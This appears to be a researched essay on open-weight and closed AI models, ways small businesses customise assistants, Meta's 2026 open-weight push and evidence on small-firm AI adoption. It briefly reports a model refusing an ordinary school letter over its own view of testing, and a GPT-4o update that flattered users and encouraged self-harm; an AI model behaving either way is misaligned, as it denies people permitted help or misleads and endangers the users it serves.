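# Open and closed AI models and customisable assistants for creators and small businesses: benefits, safety and governance

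## What open and closed models are, and how people build assistants on them

AI developers release models in two broad ways. Some publish a model as files that anyone may download and run. Others keep the files private and let people use the model over the internet, usually for a fee. In both cases, a shop owner, musician or hobbyist can now build their own assistant from a model somebody else trained.

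The files contain the model's weights. A language model produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time, and the weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until those predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Someone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model, study it and change it. Everyone else has to send requests to a company that has the weights.

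Few small businesses will train a model from scratch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. So the developer, the company or group that trained the model, decides how open it is, and the small business decides how far to customise it. People often confuse these two decisions, partly because the word "open" suggests both.

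### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the training data and code are public. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into fragments), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input.

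Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is a current example. According to *Meta's Muse Glimmer AI Runs Locally on Consumer PCs* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters (in practice, another word for weights), has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. Licences vary, and GLM-5.3, whose release Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* dates to September 2026, has its own licence.

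The requirements for open source are stricter. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

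The developer does not have to release all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as an example of data that the law may allow developers to train on but not share. Some people object that a model without its full data is not reproducible and so not really open source. The Initiative replies that requiring full data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. When volunteers tested models against the definition, OLMo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative does not certify models, so there is no official list of those that qualify.

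K2-Horizon, a recently released family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, seems to include everything on the Initiative's list. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to the weights, 380 intermediate versions saved during training, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each stage. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announced five much smaller models that take a similarly open approach.

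Everyday usage of "open-source" is looser. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* calls Muse Glimmer open-source, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the label often overstates how much a developer has shared. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied 134 discussion threads on r/LocalLLaMA, a large forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that members disagreed about whether this matters. Purists wanted the code and data. Pragmatists cared about what they could do with the release, and one of them called the source of a language model "economically useless" next to its weights. The pragmatists are mostly right for a small business that only wants a working assistant, since retraining is out of reach anyway. The missing data matters more to a researcher who wants to know what went into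 the model.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer or its partners, so that others can use it only through a controlled service. Anthropic's Claude is an example. The service may also process text before and after it reaches the model, in steps the customer cannot inspect. The developer can change or withdraw the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The same company can release both closed and open models. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, and it cannot recall those copies.

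### The range between internal use and download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model for internal use, as Google did with Flamingo. The next level is hosted access, where people use the model through a particular application, such as a chat service or the image generator Midjourney. An application programming interface (API) goes further by letting other people's software send requests to the model, so that a web shop can show the answers on its own pages. Some developers add hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private variant of the model on them. At the next level, the model's weights can be downloaded, and at the most open level, the developer releases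 the weights together with data and code.

Solaiman's scale also has a level for gradual access, now usually called staged release, in which the developer gives more people access step by step and can stop before publishing anything.

At every level of access up to and including hosted fine-tuning, the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a partner, so someone can log requests, filter them, repair the model or close an account. Publishing the weights is a bigger step than the others because it permanently removes these controls. A site that hosts the files can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will find or keep a copy.

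However, many builders who choose an open-weight model never handle the model files themselves. They pay a hosting company for each request, much as they would with a closed model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the web-hosting company Vercel showing that open-weight models' share of the traffic through its gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Software teams that use a gateway are probably quicker than most to switch models, so the share across all AI use may be much lower. One attraction is price. At developers' advertised prices, one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).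 A hosting company can monitor its customers and cut them off, just as the developer of a closed model can, but those customers can then use the same model through another host.

### Ways to customise a model, from shallow to deep

A potter who sells online might want an assistant that answers customers in her voice, drafts her social media posts and handles orders. If she customises a model to do this, she is the builder, and the result is a custom assistant. Builders may use their assistants themselves or offer them to others.

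The easiest thing she can do is write instructions. She types a page of plain text describing who the assistant is, how it talks and what it must never promise, and the software places that page before every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights; the model continues a text that begins with her page. An assistant designed mainly for its persona and for conversation is called a character.

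Her price list, firing notes and three years of customer emails won't fit comfortably on that page, so she uploads them as documents. Typically the software cuts these into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks whether the blue bowl can go in the dishwasher, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. If the price list is out of date, the assistant will quote the old price as if it were current. Lee and colleagues saw even enthusiasts on a forum show off such systems without any means of measuring their accuracy.

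To handle orders, the assistant needs tools. The builder gives the model a description of each available action, such as looking up a parcel or issuing a refund. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which may then write another request. A custom assistant that acts through tools is an agent. A builder can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that give an agent a new ability. Building an agent is harder than building an assistant without tools because it involves passwords and permissions, and because a mistake can cost money. More parties also share control. For example, the payment company can block the agent's refunds no matter who runs the model.

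Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, such as 500 customer questions paired with the replies the potter wrote. Unlike the methods above, it changes the model's weights. It can also weaken the model's safeguards (anything meant to stop harmful use, from trained refusals to outside filters), even when the builder doesn't intend it to. The developer of a closed model stores and runs the fine-tuned version, while a builder who fine-tunes an open-weight model gets her own file.

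Last, she can run the model on her own machine. This may not change how the assistant behaves, but it puts her in charge of it. The main obstacle is memory. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the largest K2-Horizon model, with 379 billion weights, fills 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several graphics processors. The smallest, with about 1.1 billion, fills 2.2 gigabytes and suits a phone. Muse Glimmer would take 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but Meta brought it under 20 by quantisation. This stores each weight less precisely, here in roughly five bits instead of sixteen, and usually lowers quality somewhat.

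Whether this saves money depends on volume. One forum member in the study by Lee and colleagues had processed eight billion fragments of text for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Those posts date from January 2025 or earlier, and prices have changed since, but a potter with thirty messages a day has far too few for the hardware to pay for itself. She would have to be doing it for privacy, or because she wants a model that nobody else can change. She would also face what the forum's members called a "sharp learning curve", with installation steps scattered over many separate projects.

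The first three rows of the table assume that a company hosts the model. If the builder runs it herself, the last row's answer on control applies to those rows too.

| Way to customise | What the builder needs | Skill | Who can monitor, change or stop the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and a persona | A page of text and an account with a service | An afternoon, no programming | The company running the model can log conversations, change the model and close the account; the builder can rewrite the text |
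| Uploaded documents | Accurate, current files | Little to start; regular checking afterwards | The same company, which may also store the files |
| Tools | Access to the shop, mail or payment systems, and a description of each action | Some programming, or a ready-made connection; care with permissions | The same company, plus every service the agent acts on, since each can revoke access |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds of good examples, and either a hosted fine-tuning service or the weights | Moderate when hosted; high on one's own hardware | Hosted: the developer, which can inspect the examples and withdraw the variant. Own copy: the builder |
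| Running the model on one's own machine | Downloaded weights and a computer with enough memory | High: installation, security and upkeep | The builder alone controls the model; outside services can still block its actions |

### The potter's assistant, built three ways

Suppose first that the potter uses a social platform. A platform is a service on which people build, publish or find assistants. This one gives her a form where she enters a name, describes her tone, adds her price list and turns on the assistant in her inbox. The potter is the builder, and the customer who writes in is the user. If the platform were Instagram, which Meta owns and equips with its own models, Meta would be both developer and platform. She could finish the setup in an evening. But the assistant can do only what the form allows, so it can handle orders only if the platform has a shop function. The company can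 also read the assistant's conversations, and can change or remove the assistant.

Her second version uses a closed model through its API. She writes a small program for her web shop, or pays a freelancer to write it. The program sends each customer's message to the developer, along with her instructions, the relevant passages from her documents and a list of tools. If she picks Claude, Anthropic is the developer, and its API is also the platform she builds on. The company that hosts her shop is a second platform, because customers find the assistant there. She is still the builder, though a freelancer would share that role. Her customers are the users when they ask about a parcel, and she is the user when she has the assistant draft a post. This version can look up orders and issue refunds. Anthropic can still change the model it uses or close her account.

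The third version runs in her studio. She downloads Muse Glimmer, installs the software to run it on a computer with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, and connects it to her shop. Meta is the developer, the potter is the builder, and the users are the same people as before. The platform is the site where she found the weights, perhaps Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models according to Gillin, and it has no role after the download. Meta cannot see the conversations, send her a repair or switch the assistant off, so she has to notice for herself if it starts offering discounts that don't exist at night. In return, the model will be the same in autumn as when she tested it in spring. By contrast, members of the forum that Lee and colleagues studied complained that unannounced changes to APIs had broken their work.

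Of the three, the API version could well be the most customised, even though it runs on a closed model. It can use her instructions, documents and tools, as well as fine-tuning if the developer offers it. She also doesn't have to alter the open model. She could download Muse Glimmer, leave every weight as Meta published it, and use it without instructions to check the spelling in her newsletter.

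## The argument for putting customisable AI in many hands

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of giving everyone an AI of their own. Since 2024 he has argued that developers should publish model weights and that every creator and small business should have an AI assistant. Meta can do either without the other, and has sometimes done so.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. When it released a version with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He said businesses wanted to adapt models to their own needs, keep their data away from outside suppliers and avoid depending on a vendor that could change its terms. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) includes his estimate that running the new Llama on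 one's own machines cost about half as much as using a closed model like GPT-4o, and his complaint that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build for phones.

Six days after the letter, Meta opened AI Studio in the US. Anyone there could use it to make a character by choosing its name, personality and tone (Meta, 2024). Creators could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer routine messages from fans, and tell it which topics to avoid. The chef Marc Murphy made a character that advises travellers on local dining customs. The same day, on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, Zuckerberg predicted that "every business is going to have an AI", according to NVIDIA's *Creators to Have Personalized AI Assistants*. AI Studio ran on Llama 3.1, whose weights were public, but people who made characters there were customising a service hosted by Meta and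 did not receive the model files.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. He warned that the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might limit what Meta released openly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Over the following year the company mixed open and proprietary releases (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Its new leading model, Muse Spark, was closed.

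On 10 August 2026 he published Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which said Meta would resume releasing some open models. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day and also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it released in October as Muse Spark Open.

On 10 August, Meta also stopped people from creating characters in AI Studio or editing existing ones. The existing characters still run, and Meta is moving them to newer models. Murphy therefore lost the ability to correct his chatbot on the same day that Zuckerberg called for giving every person the ability to direct superintelligence.

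### Which promises need open weights

Most of the essay's promises to individuals don't need open weights. Zuckerberg describes a personal agent that works around the clock on its owner's finances, health and hobbies, at little or no cost, with a private mode that even Meta can't see into. Meta could provide all of that as a closed service. It launched the agent, also called Muse, in September 2026, and promised the private mode for later in the year. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's agent runs on its own walled-off computer in the cloud. Basic use is free, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) lists subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. A version for small businesses, launched three weeks later, can connect to a firm's Instagram and Facebook advertising accounts, according to *Meta now has a version of Muse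 just for small businesses* (Bell, 2026). The owner decides which apps the agent may use, but Meta runs the model and could change or end the service, as it did with AI Studio.

Muse Spark Open, by contrast, is a model people can keep. It has 816 billion parameters, so even at one byte per weight it fills 816 gigabytes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Few small businesses own such machines, so most that want the model will rent it from a hosting company. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. The open model also appears to be a version behind, since the September announcement links the Muse agent to Muse Spark 1.3.

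Elizabeth Seger, a technology policy researcher interviewed by Filan (2023), says democratising AI can mean that more people can use it, develop it, share in its profits or have a say in how it is governed. Meta's free agent lets more people use AI, and open weights let more people develop it. Neither gives the public a say in what Meta releases. The essay leaves that decision with the company, although Meta's independent directors will now approve its safety criteria and check releases against them.

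### Cost, lock-in, data and competition

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sets out the economic case most fully. More than 200 organisations, including Meta, signed this letter, which is dated 24 July and hosted by Microsoft. It came out while some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On cost, the letter argues that most tasks don't need the best model. A business can send routine work to a small, cheap model and pay for an expensive one only when the problem is hard. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, accepts much of this. In a post on Anthropic's website three days later, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. Competition from open models may also keep prices down for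 people who never use them, provided the open models are good enough to switch to. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation, and argues that a few labs with no open competitors could charge accordingly. Given the price gaps AISI found, cost seems to me the hardest part of the case to dispute. The next section looks at what small businesses have gained.

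Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier. If a hosting company doubles its price, the potter can rent the same model elsewhere and take her fine-tuned copy with her. She couldn't do this with a character in AI Studio. Even with open weights, she still depends on the developer for the next model. When Meta turned towards closed models, downloaded copies of Llama kept working, but users had to wait to see whether a successor would come. Licences can also make it harder to leave. ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* quotes Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK, who said Llama 3 was not fully open source because its terms required cooperation with Meta above a certain commercial scale. A pottery business is unlikely to reach that scale.

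The letter's signatories say open weights let organisations control their own data. The potter has this control if she runs the model in her studio. If she rents it, the hosting company receives her customers' messages, though she can choose the host. Constantin points out that Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems is a policy that the design does not enforce, at least until an encrypted version arrives.

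The claim about competition is harder to judge. According to the letter, open weights create rivalry among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. Chatham House goes further and calls the concentration of power a fundamental AI risk that "can only be mitigated" by decentralising access. But Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source AI has not really disrupted the oligopolies, and that companies talk about democratisation to win exemptions from regulation. A commentary in Tech Policy Press finds the answer more uncertain than either side admits.

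Publishing a model's weights makes it much cheaper to build products on the model, which should increase competition among people who build them. It does less for anyone hoping to train a leading model, which still takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the letter, which suggests that they don't expect to lose their position because of open weights.

Seger's work bears on the word "only" in the Chatham House claim. She led *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report that counts wider control over AI as a benefit of releasing models. But it argues that the dangers of releasing some very capable models may outweigh the benefits, and it explores other ways to get those benefits. For example, developers can give outside researchers access without publishing the weights, and the public can take part in decisions about what to release.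 If those alternatives work, concern about concentrated power doesn't by itself settle whether to publish a particular model. However, they are slower than publishing weights that anyone can download without permission, and they need the cooperation of the companies whose power is in question.

### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks wide access also makes the world safer. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview about the essay, he said he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people raise. He argues in the essay that people want conflicting things, so a single superintelligence, however well meant, would have to favour some of them over others. He would rather have many agents, each working for a different person or business, that compete and keep one another in check.

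He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than today, when the richer side can often afford better counsel. Similarly, he argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

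The lawyer example works because a court lets each side hear and answer the other's argument, and nobody loses a house until a judge has ruled. Even so, equal access to a model doesn't mean equal power. The essay also proposes auctioning extra computing power, so a landlord with a large budget could buy more legal work than his tenant.

Hackers have an advantage over a small business such as a dental practice because they need only one way in, while the practice has to fix every serious weakness and install each repair in time. A large company might do that within hours, but a potter's web shop may be running a plug-in that she last updated in spring. Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He also mentions that Hugging Face recently used open models to patch its systems during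 a security incident. I find his long-run prediction about software plausible, but small businesses would still be vulnerable in the years before it came true.

Zuckerberg seems to see this too. He proposes that labs give the government engineers and unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early, and he accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage". The plan is sensible, but it relies on defenders having better access than everyone else for a while, and that advantage ends once a developer publishes the weights.

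### Why biology may be different

The July letter makes a similar claim about safety, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Amodei replied to this letter two weeks before Zuckerberg's essay appeared. He agreed with much of it but disputed that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought it at least as likely to favour attackers.

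His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even if the work went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up the development and rollout of Covid-19 vaccines. A software fix can be copied to millions of machines the same day, but vaccines have to be tested, manufactured and injected.

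Zuckerberg's essay asks for humility about biology, since there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

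This last step is the weakest in the essay. After a first attack, the operator of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published weights can do neither. Waiting for evidence of harm is therefore a much riskier policy for open models than for closed ones. The earlier record is also only partly reassuring, because it comes from a time when making a biological weapon took rare expertise, and the worry is that AI will supply it.

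An investor's essay in Fortune (2026) defends openness by comparing AI with science, arguing that we don't classify physics just because someone might misuse a result. But every country that has nuclear weapons keeps their design secret, while most physics is public. That precedent supports treating different AI capabilities differently. Seger made a related point when Carnegie Council asked her to weigh the fear of an AI oligopoly against the fear of misuse, replying that the term "AI" covers too many different kinds of technology.

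Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could give half of a group of people without laboratory training a model with its safeguards removed, and give the rest only the web and older models. They could measure how far each half got with harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps, including the physical ones. Other researchers could place test orders to see whether suppliers catch suspicious purchases. If the first half got little further than the second, or if the materials proved hard to obtain, Zuckerberg's position on biology would look much stronger.

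Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, a proposal that a later section examines. I think he is right that testing would be better than relying on assumptions. But these tests mainly show what a model lets an attacker do. How fast defenders can respond depends on regulators, factories and overworked system administrators, and someone would have to measure that separately. I suspect wide access will help defenders with most software in the long run, but not with pandemic weapons.

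The AI itself could also be the threat. Zuckerberg acknowledges that a system able to improve itself might become so efficient that it outmatched everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. His remedy is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity that most of it keeps serving people's own goals. The balance would then depend on a few very large companies, and the model in the potter's studio would hardly affect it. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises Alex Chalmers's argument that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate the parties and step in when something goes wrong. Zuckerberg proposes closer cooperation between labs and government, but he says little about who would step in, or how.

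### An agent that shares its user's values

In 2024 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that talk of building "this one true AI" put him off, and in the 2026 essay he applies that objection to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals. He writes that most labs use alignment to enforce a centralised set of values. He mentions an unnamed leading model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta would instead have each agent share its user's goals and values.

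A potter who wants an advertisement for an ashtray doesn't need an assistant that offers views on smoking, so one she can customise is appealing. If a billion people used a model that reflected one company's opinions, it could also narrow public debate in ways nobody voted for.

An agent that shares its user's goals becomes a problem when those goals harm someone else. Zuckerberg says only that there are "important legal and safety boundaries". Those would presumably stop an agent from writing fake reviews of a rival's shop, which is illegal in many places. But one of Meta's own examples is an agent that gets its owner a better price for a car. Suppose the owner tells it that the gearbox slips and asks it not to mention this unless the buyer does. In some places, a private seller can legally stay silent in this way. An agent that fully shared the seller's goals would say nothing, and the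 buyer would overpay.

Zuckerberg's theory suggests that the buyer's own agent would ask about the gearbox, and perhaps it would if the buyer had one as good as the seller's. But people outside the deal have no agent representing them in it. Someone might ask an agent to compile a profile of a former partner from public posts, and the former partner wouldn't know about it and so couldn't contest it.

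Human professionals face this problem too, and not all their duties are to the client. A lawyer may argue a weak case but may not lie to the court. An agent likewise needs some values that its user didn't choose. On a hosted service, the company running it chooses them, so Meta's boundaries still reflect Meta's values. Meta then differs from the labs Zuckerberg criticises only in how much it refuses. With open weights, the user may be able to remove the boundaries, which leaves the law to deal with the harm afterwards.

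He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, then alignment to individuals' interests will have been solved, because nobody would trust an agent that acted against their interests. I don't think this follows. Wide use would show that users are satisfied, but a car buyer dealing with a seller's agent isn't that agent's customer, so his complaint won't affect its sales. Users can also like an agent that serves them badly. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and customers don't reliably punish flattery.

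### Who gains from each position

Nvidia's Huang led the July letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that the company does best when that work is spread over many customers, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting shared models, also signed. So did Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which now sell access to Muse Spark Open. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so they can earn money whichever model a customer picks.

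OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they sell access to closed models. It calls for policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to fund computing power for startups and researchers, but it doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign, and cheap open models threaten its main product. Amodei writes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and that this has never been his goal. He does support, on security grounds, limits on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Both measures would also slow the Chinese labs that undercut Anthropic's prices, so the company has a commercial reason to support them as well as its stated one. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) instead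 warns that a company controlling access to the best models may start to see itself as their governor.

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away the kind of models its rivals sell. Zuckerberg said in the 2024 letter that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. That may be changing, since MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) describes the new business tools as a search for revenue. A free agent that manages a shop's advertising account should also help Meta's advertising business. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* reports that Meta ran advertisements in 2020 saying it was standing up to Apple for small businesses, while Apple's privacy changes threatened Meta's own income.

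The essay also defends distillation and argues for fewer restrictions on training data, both of which would help a developer trying to catch up. Nolan suggests that the return to open weights may be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Meta could close its models again once it has caught up. A small business relying on Muse Spark Open would be wise to keep its own copy of the weights and the licence, and to avoid plans that depend on the next release.

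## What creators and small businesses have gained so far

In the trial most relevant to Zuckerberg's promise to small businesses, an AI assistant hurt some owners and may have helped others. Otis and colleagues ran it in Kenya and published it as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in food, farming, car washing and other trades. A random half got a WhatsApp contact that connected them to GPT-4, instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got an online business training guide. The adviser was the simplest kind of custom assistant, a closed model with written instructions.

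From May to November 2023, the first group could ask the assistant anything about their business, as often as they liked. On average, their revenues and profits were about the same as the other group's. But the effect depended on how well a business had been doing before the trial. In the weaker half, owners with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than owners without it, while in the stronger half they did about 15% better. The published paper says only that the stronger owners "may have benefited", but the difference between the two halves is better established.

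*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains why strong and weak business owners got different results from AI. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, which mixed generic suggestions with ideas that suited the particular business. Weaker owners more often followed the generic advice to cut prices or buy advertising, and their margins shrank. One stronger owner began renting out gaming accessories at a cybercafe, and another sold cold sodas to customers waiting at a car wash.

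GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give fewer bad suggestions. The adviser also had only the information that owners typed in. With access to the car wash's accounts, it might have detected that the business couldn't afford a price cut. The researchers suggest giving such tools more information about each business, which would support customising them more than the study did.

Two trials now under way may add to this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in Kampala that gives half of 332 entrepreneurs a customised model to help them understand their customers and increase demand. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes another in Tanzania, where some of the 3,000 participants can phone an assistant that answers spoken questions in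 Kiswahili. The comparison group in Uganda gets no assistant, so that trial should show whether a customised assistant helps, but it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have done as well.

### Customer service and new businesses

AI has done better at narrower jobs. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised experiments on a large online marketplace whose sellers are mostly small businesses. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought produced the biggest gain, raising sales by up to 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of search queries each added roughly 2–3%. Advertising had the weakest results, ranging down to no detectable effect. Buyers didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings, so the chatbot probably didn't lead people to buy things they later regretted.

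Without the chatbot, shoppers had no live help before buying. That comparison fits a potter who is asleep when a shopper in another time zone asks whether a bowl is dishwasher-safe. If she usually replies within the hour, she should expect a smaller gain. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to benefit more, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on. The marketplace designed and ran all the tools, so its sellers had nothing to build. Two of the five researchers had consulted for the marketplace, and a third worked there.

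These results are a poor guide for a musician whose AI version answers fans. Someone asking about a bowl wants a correct answer and may not care who typed it, but a fan may want the musician's attention. That fan could feel cheated by a fluent, accurate reply from software. An AI version could save the musician hours of typing and still give fans less of what they will pay for. To judge whether it helps, a researcher would have to follow subscriptions and income for months and tell some fans more clearly than others that they are talking to a machine.

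Knowing where to use AI also seems to matter. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 high-growth startups, researchers told some firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth of firms, and high-growth startups have more room to reorganise than a small business such as a pottery studio. Still, the firms gained from information that a cheaper or downloadable model would not have given them.

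AI may also help people start businesses. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, find 20% more startup formation in industries whose tasks are more exposed to generative AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares local areas before and after the release of ChatGPT and finds that areas with a high level of AI gained about five extra new firms a quarter. Small firms accounted for the whole increase. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and other changes could have affected the same industries and places. A new firm also doesn't necessarily provide its owner with a good income.

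### How many small firms use AI

Official surveys find that roughly a fifth of small firms use AI, but they define "use" differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) counts a business as using AI if it did so in any business function in the past two weeks. Older American figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which left out simple tasks like drafting emails.

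European surveys count firms that use at least one AI technology, broadly defined. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, gives chatbots, facial recognition and autonomous robots as examples. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts use among EU businesses at 20.0% in 2025, but only about 9% used AI to generate text, speech or code. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* notes that the EU figures cover businesses with ten or more employees, so they exclude people who work alone. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* relays 2024 figures by business size from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. The OECD (2026) reports the share of firms using AI across its member countries with data.

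| Figures | What counts as use | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Under 20% (four or fewer employees) | 37% (250 or more employees) |
| OECD countries, 2025 (OECD) | The firm reports using AI | 17.4% | 52.0% |
| EU, 2024 (Eurostat, from Inzonex) | At least one AI technology | 11% | 41% |
| Ireland, 2025 (CSO) | AI technologies in some capacity | 17.2% | 57.7% |

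Small firms are adopting AI quickly but falling further behind large ones. ICSB, an international small-business association, reports from OECD data that use rose between 2023 and 2025 from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones, widening the gap from about 23 percentage points to 35. In a US Census survey, use by firms with fewer than 20 employees did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, finds that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions.

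Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on owners' memories. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. By December 2025, 26.1% of the bank's small-business customers with employees had done so, as had 15.3% of those without. The typical paying firm spent about $30 a month. These figures exclude free tools and AI features inside other software, and they include firms that paid once and stopped.

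*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), a survey of 2,018 firms, comes closer to showing what owners do with AI. It found that 61% used it, a much higher share than in the official surveys, mainly because Amazon, Rakuten and other online platforms sent the questionnaire to businesses already selling through them. Three-quarters of the AI users were "novices" who relied on simple, ready-made tools for isolated tasks, and fewer than one in ten combined complex and tailored systems. About a fifth of the firms reported a significant or transformational effect, and over half reported at least a moderate one. The results weight each country equally, so 23 American firms count as much as 1,376 Japanese ones. Small differences may therefore not mean much, but the prevalence of ready-made tools is clear.

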